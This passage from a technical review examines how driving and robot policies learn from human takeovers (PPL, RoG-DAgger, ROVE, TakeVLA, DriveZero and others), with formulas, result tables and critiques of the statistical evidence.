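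To test the effect of skill, they compared these ten people with ten who hadn't practised, half of whom had no driving licence. The average training reward was −0.21 (standard deviation 0.14) with the practised group and −0.48 (0.17) with the unpractised group. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.11 and conclude that their method doesn't require skilled participants. The published figures don't fit this conclusion well. If the standard deviations describe the variation between participants, the two averages are almost four standard errors apart, which would be strong evidence that practice matters. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference between people with and without a licence, but with five in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

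Another experiment shows why researchers should judge a policy after human guidance ends. Fifteen other people guided an already trained policy for ten drives, and the policy then continued alone for 20. During the guided drives, all three methods earned almost the same reward, between 1.02 and 1.06. Afterwards, Hug-DRL averaged 0.92, IA-RL 0.76 and HI-RL 0.19, although results varied widely between participants.

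### When the "human" is a program

In much of the later work, a program replaces the human. PHIL's main supervisor was a network trained on human driving, and Tian and colleagues assumed that humans act optimally. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used a real person for one comparison and a neural network for the rest, including every test of which components mattered. They explain that experiments with people take a long time and vary a lot between trials.

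A method has to cope with variation in how people supervise. In Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive tests, their method reached 81% success when a network supervised it and drove 1,800 of the 10,000 training steps. When a person supervised, the method reached 76%, and the person drove 2,900 steps, about 60% more than the network. The difference in success could be due to chance.

The network's takeovers also suited the method unusually well. The method assumes that a takeover means the car's predicted path was bad. This was true by design, because the network took over exactly when the same kind of prediction showed a crash, a road departure or very slow driving in the next second. A person might take over because of something the prediction left out, or fail to take over at all.

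PHIL's test with random actions covers bad corrections but not late ones. A researcher could make a scripted supervisor more realistic by delaying each takeover by a random amount between zero and three seconds, skipping a fifth of them and adding some that aren't needed. If a method's advantage disappears under these conditions, it probably depended on the supervisor's consistency.

### Carrying a correction into the future

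Cai and colleagues' predictive preference learning (PPL) tries to learn more from each correction and to get the supervisor to act earlier. Once a second, PPL predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and shows this path on the supervisor's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over before the car reaches the danger and controls it for the next ten steps.

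Early takeovers create a gap in the training data, because the car never enters the dangerous states. PPL fills it with predicted ones. Suppose the supervisor brakes at a gap of 30 metres, where the policy would have held its speed. PPL predicts the states the car would have passed through, with gaps of 29, 28, 27 and 26 metres, and records in each that the human prefers braking to holding speed. It then minimises

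−log σ(β log π(aᴴ|s) − β log π(aᴾ|s))

over these states. Here aᴴ is the human's action, aᴾ is the policy's, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to brake and less likely to hold its speed. A second term trains the policy to copy the human in the states where the takeover took place. PPL has no critic and uses no reward.

Increasing the number of predicted states, L, makes the training states better match those the policy visits, but it also makes the labels wrong more often. The human chose how hard to brake for a gap of 30 metres, where 1.7 m/s² is enough. The car needs 1.9 at 26 metres and 2.5 at 20 metres, so the copied label gets less accurate as the gap closes. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the human, and each of these effects changes one part of it.

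In MetaDrive, success rose as the horizon L increased from two to four steps, then levelled off and eventually fell. The best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds, which is much shorter than a typical reaction time. It also runs forward from the takeover, so it doesn't label the steps before the takeover. PPL's only protection against late takeovers is the predicted path shown on the screen.

The table shows the results with a real person after 10,000 training steps.

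| Method | Steps driven by human | Success | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,200 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

PPL learned fastest, in about 12 minutes. The older methods had less training here than in their own papers, so the table shows how quickly each method learns, not how well it eventually drives.

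The tests with the network as supervisor show that the predicted states matter. When Cai and colleagues removed the preference loss and only copied the takeovers, success fell from 81% to 42%. When they kept the predicted states but only copied the human's action in them, without marking the policy's action as worse, success was 36%. The network followed the same takeover rule each time, so these drops can't come from a person reacting differently to the display.

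PPL's predictions were close to perfect in most tests, because it ran the simulator forward. A simpler version, which treats all other traffic as stationary, did almost as well, with 78% success. In the truck example, this version would predict a gap of 10 metres after one second instead of the true 20, so it would overestimate the danger.

Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best correction. PPL repeats the preference from each takeover in four more states, which makes good corrections go further but also spreads bad ones, such as needless takeovers.

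### Relabelling the seconds before

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) relabels the states before a failure. Its supervisor is a program with access to the simulator's data on other road users. The paper uses this method to improve SimLingo, an existing model that drives from a front camera.

They first checked whether such labels would have prevented the crash. They let SimLingo drive until it crashed, ran a widely used expert program on the moments before the crash, and simulated the expert's plans. Of the plans from the last second before the crash, 43% still led to a collision, as did 30% of those from the last two seconds. The expert mostly braked fully along its planned route, which was often too late. An early mistake therefore needs to be labeled early, because a label close to the crash may teach an action that doesn't work.

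RoG-DAgger has the expert try more options. If full braking won't avoid the collision, the expert shifts the path sideways in 20-centimetre steps, up to three metres, and simulates each version. At junctions, it also tries slowing down without stopping. It chooses the first plan that stays in the lane and avoids every predicted collision.

RoG-DAgger collects data in two runs. In one, the expert takes over only after a collision or another violation. The method keeps the two seconds before the violation, labelled with what the expert would have done at each moment, and the two seconds of recovery afterwards. In the other run, the expert takes over near the estimated point of no return, the last moment when it can still find a safe plan. The expert normally waits until braking alone would fail and the predicted collision is less than a second away. This gives the model examples of escaping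 from states as dangerous as the expert can handle.

Zhong and colleagues also discard examples from before a collision if the other road user was outside the camera's view. If the expert brakes for a motorcycle that the camera doesn't capture, the example looks like braking on an empty road, and copying it would teach the model to brake needlessly. A human supervisor can create the same problem by reacting to something that is visible in a mirror but not detected by the policy's sensors.

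On Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes, RoG-DAgger raised the success rate from 66.4% for the paper's version of SimLingo to 73.5%. Ordinary takeover training with the standard expert reached only 66.7%. The standard expert drove better, with 92% success compared with 82% for RoG-DAgger's expert, which could react only to what the camera could see. An expert that drives better can thus teach less effectively, although ordinary takeover training also lacked RoG-DAgger's improved takeover timing.

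Removing the labels from before the takeovers reduced the success rate to 68.0%. Removing either the takeover timing or the camera-view filter reduced it to 69.9%. Zhong and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so chance may explain part of these smaller differences. On another benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% to 66% in unfamiliar scenes. It hardly changed in familiar scenes, where the driving score, which also counts violations, fell from 82.6 to 80.2.

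### Judging the quality of a correction

*ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics and several universities, assumes that human corrections vary in quality. In its experiments, people wearing motion-capture equipment took control of a humanoid robot when it was about to fail. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back while they adjusted to its posture. The ROVE team calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

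ROVE places its penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the operator's hesitation counts as part of the failure and not as part of the recovery. Every other step costs 1, and success ends the task with 0. A critic learns the value of each state from these rewards. ROVE then judges a short sequence of actions by the change in value:

advantage = rewards during the sequence + value at the end − value at the start

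Suppose the value falls from −40 to −300 over 16 steps. The advantage is −16 − 300 + 40 = −276, so the sequence made things worse, whoever was in control. If the operator then raises the value to −60 over the next 16 steps, the advantage is +224. ROVE labels the best 30% of sequences as good and the rest as bad, and trains the policy to tell them apart. In driving, the same calculation could help with late takeovers, because the value should start to fall when the policy makes its mistake rather than when the human reacts.

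ROVE's critic is deliberately optimistic, so that poor corrections don't lower the value of a state that a better operator could have rescued. It weights errors by τ when the outcome was better than expected and by 1 − τ when it was worse. If half of the attempts from some state return −20 and half return −100, an ordinary critic learns a value of −60, while ROVE's critic with τ = 0.9 learns −28.

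This optimism would be risky in traffic. In the earlier overtaking example, where one attempt in 100 ended in a crash and the true mean was 0.89, a critic with τ = 0.9 would learn a value of about 0.99, so the crash would barely affect its estimate. The critic can't distinguish a bad outcome caused by a clumsy operator from one caused by bad luck.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the human corrections, did worse than the policy did before any corrections, and its robot often hesitated. This is direct evidence that copying corrections can do harm when the humans are struggling. The evidence on penalty timing is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50% in otherwise identical tests, but with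 20 attempts each, the difference is only three successes.

### Which remedy suits which fault?

| Fault | Relabelling the past (RoG-DAgger) | Predicting the future (PPL) | Judging quality (ROVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late takeover | Labels the two seconds before a failure | Shows the danger early, but leaves earlier steps unlabelled | Can locate the mistake where the value falls |
| Needless takeover | Drops examples where expert and policy nearly agree | Repeats the error in predicted states | Still penalises the policy |
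| Missed danger | Relabels it if it ends in a violation | Learns nothing from it | Penalises it only if the task fails |
| Clumsy correction | Simulates the expert's plans before using them | Copies it | Can label it as bad |

Relabelling deals with a late takeover most directly, but it needs an expert that can choose the action for thousands of past states. A program can do this in a simulator, but a person would have to review recordings and couldn't easily check whether a different action would have worked. PPL needs only a short prediction and uses scarce human time well, so it suits an attentive supervisor whose corrections are reliable. Judging quality requires the least from the supervisor and the most from the critic, which has to estimate the value of dangerous states accurately before it has much data about them.

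A designer could combine them, for example by using a critic to find where the value began to fall and relabelling only from that point. The designer could also give the whole event top priority, including the seconds before onset, so that the mistake is replayed as often as its correction. This would be especially useful for logs from production cars, where takeovers also come late and nobody can drive the same seconds again.

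## Does it work with real cars and large driving models?

Nearly all the driving results so far come from simulators. A physical car can't learn from thousands of crashes, so it gets little practice and depends on the person supervising it. Researchers have still trained small policies this way, and carmakers now use takeovers to improve large models that already drive production cars.

### Learning on a private road

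In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road using one camera. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. A takeover therefore brought no separate penalty, but the policy lost the reward it could have earned by driving further.

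The algorithm was DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, with prioritised replay. While the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane, the onboard computer made 250 updates in about 25 seconds. In one version, another network first compressed each camera image into a short summary.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
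| Driving straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

These are the best results for each version, on one short road at no more than 10 km/h. Kendall and colleagues didn't compare prioritised replay with uniform replay, so the effect of prioritisation is unknown.

The safety driver could also erase an episode that ended for a reason unrelated to the policy, such as another driver wanting to use the road. The program then restored the model to its earlier state. This keeps needless takeovers from affecting the model, as long as the driver reports why each one happened.

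Kendall and colleagues warn that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, which weakens the training signal. In the faster version, episodes averaged about 18 metres. A car that needs one takeover every 50,000 miles, the Californian rate for 2021, would get the same signal about 4.5 million times less often per metre driven.

### Learning among pedestrians

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an unmanned ground vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Their method, H-DSAC, extends proxy value propagation and keeps its value labels of +1 and −1.

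Unlike the original, H-DSAC has a critic that predicts both the average return Q and its spread σ. By the published formulas, the force with which a training target moves the average is

(target − Q) / σ²

If the target is 0.5 above the estimate, the force is 0.5 when σ is 1 and 2 when σ is 0.5. The critic therefore gives less weight to situations whose outcomes are harder to predict, which may include many of the dangerous ones.

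Other programs located the vehicle and detected obstacles, so the policy did not have to interpret raw images. It received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 distances to nearby objects and the next 30 points on the route. A human supervised 100,000 steps of driving. At ten steps a second, this takes 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two.

At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the human took over often. Takeovers became less frequent until about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic and the rate jumped, but it fell again by 60,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without help, and in later tests it also completed a second route it had not trained on.

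This shows that a policy can learn a modest driving task on a real vehicle in an afternoon. The researchers tested no other method on the vehicle, so the result doesn't show whether H-DSAC is better at this than other methods. They also don't report the number of test drives, and they show the takeover rate only as a curve.

Their MetaDrive tests do compare H-DSAC with proxy value propagation, using three runs of each. The success rates were close, at 0.83 for H-DSAC and 0.80 for proxy value propagation. H-DSAC had a lower collision cost per drive, 0.31 compared with 0.65, a difference of almost five standard errors. No test varied how often the algorithm sampled takeover steps.

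A vehicle can also ask for the takeover itself. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe SAGE, which calculates a "fear" score from the predicted cost of violations and the uncertainty of the prediction, much like the risk score in GTR2L. SAGE hands control to an expert when this score exceeds a threshold:

τ = τₘₐₓ − ρ(τₘₐₓ − τₘᵢₙ)

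Here ρ measures how poorly SAGE has recently predicted what would happen next. Suppose ρ runs from 0 to 1 and the limits are 0.2 and 0.6. A fear score of 0.5 then leaves the policy in control on a familiar road, where ρ is near 0, but triggers a takeover on an unfamiliar one, where ρ is near 1.

SAGE still stores takeover steps in a replay buffer and learns from them through both reinforcement learning and imitation. Its physical tests used a mobile robot, not a car. A request for help from the vehicle could help the supervisor notice a problem sooner, but a vehicle that is confidently wrong won't send one.

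### From a live buffer to a takeover log

The policies on these vehicles were small and learned as they drove. Carmakers increasingly use end-to-end models, large networks that turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path. These models first learn by imitating a lot of expert driving, and they usually have no critic.

If every customer's car kept learning on the road, each would soon run a different policy that nobody had tested. It is easier to run one fixed version on the whole fleet, record the takeovers and train a new version offline. This further training of a finished model is called post-training.

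Offline training makes some problems harder because the new policy can't try its own actions on the road. Engineers can train the model to copy the human, treat the takeover as a sign that the model's plan was worse than some alternative, or rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the model practise there. They can still give rare events more weight by choosing which minutes of driving to keep and how often to sample them.

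### A warning one second earlier

*Learning from Mistakes*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, combines copying with practice in rebuilt scenes. Its method, TakeVLA, improves SimLingo, the vision-language-action model that RoG-DAgger also starts from. Before SimLingo plans a path, it writes a short description of what it should do and why, and this text influences the path.

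SimLingo drives in CARLA while a rule-based expert with full access to the simulator's data runs in the background. The expert takes control for 2.5 seconds in any of these cases:

- It would slow down behind another vehicle, and SimLingo has failed to do so for half a second.
- At constant speeds, the car would collide within one second.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lane.

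TakeVLA trains the model to copy the expert's driving during the takeover. It also rewrites the accompanying text to match the cause of the takeover. For example, "Decelerate to stay behind" a vehicle becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision".

For the second before the takeover, the method has no expert action to copy, so it supplies only the text:

loss = text loss + (1 − m) × action loss

Here m is 1 for steps before the takeover and 0 for all others. A text label suits this purpose well because an instruction to slow down is right at a gap of either 15 or 30 metres, while the braking that is right at 15 metres is too hard at 30. The model can set the braking force itself.

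Each round of training adds about 40,000 takeover samples and 10,000 samples from before takeovers to 3.1 million frames of ordinary expert driving. Under uniform sampling, the new samples would make up 1.6% of the first round's training data. TakeVLA sets their share at 20%, the best of the values Gao and colleagues tried, so it draws each new sample about 15 times as often as each old one. It uses each new sample about 16 times, which carries much less risk of overfitting than the 6,400 uses per sample in the earlier buffer example.

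The next stage, Scenario Dreaming, trains the model by reinforcement learning. The program rebuilds two seconds of a takeover scene as a simple map of moving boxes, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model proposes eight responses, and the program simulates each. At every simulated step, the reward falls by the distance between the car and the expert's path, and by another 30 if the car hits something.

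TakeVLA has no critic. It compares each response's total reward R with those of the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

For a group of four responses with rewards of −5, −10, −10 and −35, the mean is −15 and the standard deviation is 11.7, so the advantages are 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. Training makes the first three responses more likely and the last one, which ended in a collision, less likely.

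The next table shows results on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes. All rows but the last come from the first round of training. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for violations, and the last column is the average time to collision (TTC) with road users ahead.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Driving score | Success (%) | Average TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
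| SimLingo alone | 84.79 | 64.84 | 7.23 |
| Copying takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52 | 7.56 |
| Rewritten text | 86.73 | 68.04 | 7.53 |
| Text labels before takeovers | 87.25 | 68.35 | 7.99 |
| Scenario Dreaming | 87.79 | 68.81 | 8.16 |
| Two more rounds | 89.72 | 73.73 | 8.08 |

The full method raised the driving score by 4.93 points and the success rate by 8.89. In the first round, simply copying takeovers produced most of the gain in success. Each technique added to that changed the success rate by about half a percentage point, or one route in 220, which could easily be chance. The two further rounds, which used new takeovers from the improved model, added more than any of these techniques.

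The labels before takeovers mainly increased the average TTC. The car's speed relative to surrounding traffic hardly changed, so slower driving doesn't explain the increase. But the average can rise without any improvement in the dangerous cases. If two encounters have TTCs of 1 and 13 seconds, increasing the longer one to 15 seconds raises the average from 7 to 8 but leaves the near miss unchanged.

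TakeVLA also helped the car avoid getting stuck, a fault that puts nobody in danger. SimLingo normally relies on a fixed rule that nudges the car forward if it has stood still for too long. Without this rule, SimLingo ran out of time on 12.4% of routes, compared with 9.2% after TakeVLA's training. Training on takeovers that happened because the car was stuck probably explains at least part of the drop.

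RoG-DAgger reached nearly the same success rate, 73.5%, starting from a similar version of SimLingo and using relabelled examples without reinforcement learning. The two studies used different training data, so their results don't show which method is better, but they give little reason to think the reinforcement learning stage is essential. Gao and colleagues suspect that later rounds bring smaller gains because the expert can see things the front camera doesn't capture.

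### Other ways to use a takeover

TakeAD, an earlier method, teaches a model preferences from takeovers by an expert program in simulation. It compares pairs of options from fixed sets of paths and control actions, according to *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues list its success rate on Bench2Drive as 40.8%, far below TakeVLA's. But TakeAD improves a different kind of model, one that doesn't use language, so the gap is weak evidence of how valuable its preferences are.

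*CoReVLA* (2025) describes a model that learns from human takeovers. The model first trains on questions and answers about driving. People then supervise it in an immersive simulator, where they can react to dangerous scenes safely, and the method turns their takeovers into preferences. These takeovers include real human delays and mistakes, which TakeVLA's rule-based expert leaves out.

DRARL starts from disengagements on real roads. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the method infers the likely reason for each one and generates similar scenes in a simulator, where the policy trains by reinforcement learning. The reason matters because a car that missed its exit needs different training from one that braked too late. If the method infers the wrong reason, the policy trains on the wrong problem.

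*DTCCL* (2025) turns each disengagement of an automated bus into many training examples. A program in the cloud keeps the route and moves the surrounding road users to create safe and unsafe versions of the scene, which the policy learns to tell apart. This improved overall planning performance on urban bus routes by 48.6% compared with retraining on the disengagements directly. Varying the scenes may also reduce overfitting, because the policy no longer sees the same few scenes with every vehicle in the same place.

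### Moving the driver's correction earlier

Ren and colleagues used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One corresponding author lists an address at Changan, a Chinese carmaker. Drivers or safety testers supervise the cars, which use seven cameras and lidar. Ten times a second, the driving model proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest.

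When someone takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments with about four million frames. Saving only these minutes counters dilution, because the six seconds before a takeover make up a tenth of each recording. Not all takeovers concern danger. Before filtering, 36% involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

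Suppose the driver will take over in two seconds. The next six seconds of the recording then contain two seconds of the model's mistake and four of the human's correction. A model that copies all six seconds learns to make the mistake and then correct it.

Ren and colleagues therefore move the correction forward in time. If p(u) is the car's recorded position u seconds from now, the shifted path is

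p(u + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. With Δ = 1.5, the correction in the example starts in half a second instead of two.

A shifted path may not fit the car's current movement. Suppose a driver brakes at 3.3 m/s², as in the earlier late takeover. Half a second before the braking begins, a 2.5-second shift gives a path that starts two seconds into the braking, 6.6 m/s slower than the car is moving. The method rejects any path whose starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, as this one does, or whose direction differs by more than 30 degrees.

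Starting a correction earlier in time also starts it further back on the road. At 10 m/s, a right turn that starts two seconds early begins 20 metres before the junction and could take the car over the kerb. Some of the shifted paths left the road, so the method treats all shifted paths only as candidates.

It adds the model's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or shrunk versions of each. Multiplying the forward distances by 0.7, for example, turns a plan that covers 60 metres into a slower one that covers 42. These plans provide an alternative when the takeover was needless or the shifted correction doesn't fit. Including the recorded path, each frame has 134 candidates.

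A separate network, the scorer, then rates the candidates. Like a critic, it estimates which option is better, but it learns without a reward. One part of its training teaches it to favour the candidate closest to what the car did in the recording. This part gets a tenth of its usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover, because the recorded driving may not be a good example to follow.

The other part applies only to those six seconds and lowers the score of the recorded path:

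loss = log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_others is a type of average of the other candidates' scores. The loss is 2.13 when the recorded path scores 2 points above this average and 0.13 when it scores 2 points below. The loss doesn't indicate which alternative is right, so the scorer has to learn that from normal driving and from what humans did after takeovers.

Every moment in the window gets this same negative label. A six-second path that starts five seconds before takeover onset is mostly the model's driving, but in one that starts one second before onset, five seconds are the human's correction. Penalising the later path makes sense if the human reacted late, but if the human's timing was good, the label penalises a sound response.

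To create the new training data, the method replaces the recorded path with a candidate only within the six-second window, and only if the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. It replaced the path in about 34% of the frames in the window. The researchers then trained the parts of the model that plan and select paths and left the rest unchanged. The car doesn't need the scorer, so the update doesn't slow the model down.

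### Results in rebuilt scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the updated model in scenes from other takeover logs. They rebuilt each scene with Gaussian splatting, which can render what the cameras and lidar would detect from a slightly different position. The model controlled the car, and other road users repeated their recorded movements.

The table gives success rates in per cent over 587 scenes. "Direct imitation" copies the recorded paths, and "reward fine-tuning" trains the model to raise the scorer's rating directly.

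| Scene | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Reward fine-tuning | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 79.0 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 51.0 |
| Junction | 67.7 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
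| All scenes | 70.87 | 75.30 | 77.34 | 81.60 |

The method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than direct imitation, a gain of 6.3 percentage points over imitation. If the scenes were independent samples for each model, the standard error of that gain would be about 2.4 points, so it is probably not just luck in the choice of scenes. But each version appears to have been trained only once, and another training run might have given a different result.

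In one scene, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed model brakes at no more than about 2.5 m/s² and hits them. The updated model starts braking earlier, reaches about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stops. The shifted corrections should produce this kind of change.

The ablation tests show how much the result depends on the choice of candidates and the negative label. The number of valid scenes varied slightly between tests, so the full method scores 81.5% in the first five rows and 81.4% in the comparison for the last row.

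| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.5 |
| No random variations of the model's plans | 73.2 |
| Five variations of each plan instead of three | 78.6 |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 75.3 |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9 |
| Scorer trained without the negative label | 77.2 |

Shifting corrections alone doesn't explain the gain. With all five shifts but no variations of the model's plans, success was 73.2%, slightly lower than for direct imitation. With the variations included, adding the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised success by 5.6 points. This would make sense if many drivers reacted at least two seconds late, which is plausible given the range of measured takeover times.

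Some of these differences may still be noise. Five variations of each plan did 2.9 points worse than three, which is hard to explain because the scorer can ignore bad candidates. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger pool isn't always better. It could also mean that results vary by a few points between training runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

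They also tested the scorer by itself, on expert driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the path it chose was 1.56 metres from the expert's on average, compared with 1.75 metres without the negative label. The best available candidate was 0.33 metres away. But the method uses the scorer just before takeovers, where there is no expert path to check it against.

Recorded drivers in the rebuilt scenes can't brake to let the car in or react when it stops early. Ren and colleagues list checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, and for whether the model produced a valid path. They don't mention checking whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover. They suggest that carmakers could send such updates to production cars, but report no road test of the updated model.

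### Training without takeovers

A simulator that provides enough dangerous situations could make takeovers unnecessary. *DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi EV's automated-driving team, takes this approach. The team first trains a teacher policy, DriveRL, which receives the exact positions of other road users. DriveRL learns only by reinforcement learning, never by copying human driving. Its simulated worlds start from 922,703 recorded scenes, which supply the starting positions and destinations.

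The simulator runs 196,608 worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. If every world completes a full 22-second drive for each of the 2,400 updates, the policy gets about 330 years of driving experience in 21 hours. With this much data, its on-policy algorithm can discard old experience, so it needs no replay buffer. Nobody has to prevent crashes in the simulator, so the policy learns directly from the consequences of its own mistakes.

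On each step without a crash or other serious failure, the policy earns a reward proportional to the product of six scores between 0 and 1, for safety, comfort and obeying the rules. If all six are 0.9, the product is 0.53. If one safety score then falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.06, so a dangerous step earns almost nothing, however comfortable it is. If the scores were added instead, the designer would have to weight safety heavily enough that comfort couldn't make up for danger.

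DriveZero, the model that drives from cameras alone, learns by copying the teacher's paths. On NAVSIM, a test that judges short planned paths in recorded scenes, it scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers. With extra simulated training scenes, it scored 95.3, but a higher total doesn't mean that it is safer than a human. The humans scored a perfect 100 for both avoiding collisions and time to collision, while DriveZero without the extra scenes scored 99.0 and 96.0. It made up the difference by driving further, scoring 93.1 for progress compared with the humans' 87.5.

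An ablation test trained a smaller model on either human paths or the teacher's paths. The model scored 93.92 with human paths and 93.61 with one teacher path per scene. It scored 94.41 when the researchers also gave the teacher alternative destinations and added the resulting paths to the training data. The teacher's main advantage is that it can show several ways to drive through the same scene, whereas a recording shows only one.

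The benefit was clearer on HUGSIM, a harder test in which the model's actions affect what it sees next. With the extra simulated scenes, DriveZero scored 46.6, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system, which also trained without human paths. DriveZero completed only 54.5% of the route length on average, so it was still far from reliable there.

Nobody has tested DriveZero, TakeVLA and Ren and colleagues' method on the same scenes, so there is no direct evidence on whether takeovers or large-scale simulation work better. Simulation provides far more practice, but only with the kinds of behaviour its designers included. In the reported training, most of DriveRL's background vehicles followed a simple car-following rule, and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements. Takeovers can capture situations the simulator lacks, such as the street cleaner who walked into a car's path in one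 of Ren and colleagues' logs.

The two approaches can also work together, because takeovers help identify scenes worth rebuilding. Ren and colleagues describe World Engine, a system that searches fleet logs for critical scenes and generates dangerous variations of them for training. They say it improved driving in road tests.

### Evidence from the road

The carmakers' papers contain little evidence from public roads. Xiaomi EV has put DriveRL on a small fleet and shown it driving on a crowded urban street, but doesn't report the distance driven or the number of takeovers. The version on the road received its data from separate detection and mapping programs, so the demonstration doesn't test the camera-only model. Gao and colleagues worked entirely in CARLA, and Ren and colleagues tested their update only in rebuilt scenes.

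A carmaker with a large fleet could measure the effect directly by running the old and new versions over similar routes and counting takeovers. If takeovers are independent, detecting a 20% reduction with 80% probability would require about 350 takeovers with the old version and 280 with the new one. Ren and colleagues had more than 11,000 takeovers, so fleets already produce enough data for such a test.

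Drivers might take over less often just because they trust the new version more, so the carmaker would also need to compare near misses, which the cars' sensors can measure whether or not the driver takes over.

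## How is ordinary driving protected, and how can both aims be tested?

Training that emphasises danger can make a policy better at avoiding trucks that brake without warning but worse at ordinary driving. The policy may forget common skills because it seldom trains on them, or become so cautious that it slows down or stops when nothing is wrong.

### Forgetting and over-caution

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for emergencies and empty roads, so an update that improves its braking behind a truck can also change how it takes a gentle bend. Later updates repair the damage if the training data contain enough ordinary driving, but otherwise the damage builds up.

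*MindDrive* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a driving model that uses language. The model did best after two rounds of this training. With more rounds, its driving score fell from 78.0 to 73.7 and its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%. *MindDrive* attributes the decline to forgetting, in which the model overfitted its recent experience and lost some of its earlier understanding of scenes.

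A policy may be over-cautious because its training rewarded caution, even if it has forgotten nothing. When Wasif and colleagues removed RAIL's penalty on safety overrides, the car's average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and its success rate from 0.85 to 0.74. Violations also fell slightly, so the slower car would have scored better on a test that counted only violations.

*ScenePilot* (2026) describes a program that creates dangerous scenes and uses them to retrain a driving policy. It warns that too much of this training may produce a policy that just stops the car. The paper therefore tests saved versions of the policy at regular intervals and reports the best one. This avoids reporting a policy that stops, as long as the test score rewards movement, but it doesn't prevent training from drifting toward one. Picking the best of several versions also inflates the result.

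Replaying more ordinary driving helps against forgetting. It does little against over-caution if the reward itself favours driving slowly.

### Keeping ordinary driving in the batch

In prioritised replay, the small constant ε gives every step a minimum priority. Suppose the critic now predicts all 29,700 ordinary steps in the example buffer perfectly, but still has an error of 19.4 on each of the 300 takeover steps. The table shows how much of each batch then comes from ordinary driving for different values of ε and the exponent α.

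| Minimum priority ε | α = 1 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 21% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 81% | 95% |

A higher minimum or a lower α protects ordinary driving but uses more draws on steps that the critic already predicts well. Some of those draws are still useful, because the algorithm can't detect that the critic is forgetting an ordinary road until it draws that road again. With ε = 0.001 and α = 1, it draws each ordinary step about once in 46,000 batches, so most would leave the buffer before being drawn. With α = 0.6, it draws each one about once in 1,100 batches.

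A fixed share of old data gives a firmer guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. TakeVLA draws 20% of its samples from takeover data and 80% from the original training data. When Gao and colleagues varied the takeover share from 10% to 100%, the driving score and success rate peaked at 20%, declined gradually as the share rose, and were lowest with takeover data alone.

This experiment changed only the share of takeover data, so it is direct evidence that too much does harm. But Gao and colleagues tested every version on the same difficult routes, each built around one of 44 kinds of interaction with other road users or the road, so the results don't show how ordinary commuting changed. The protection also requires the carmaker to store old data and use it for 400,000 of the 500,000 samples in each pass of training.

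### Limiting how far the policy can change

Designers can also restrict the changes that training makes. In its reinforcement learning stage, TakeVLA adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier policy:

loss = policy loss + 0.1 × KL(π‖π_ref)

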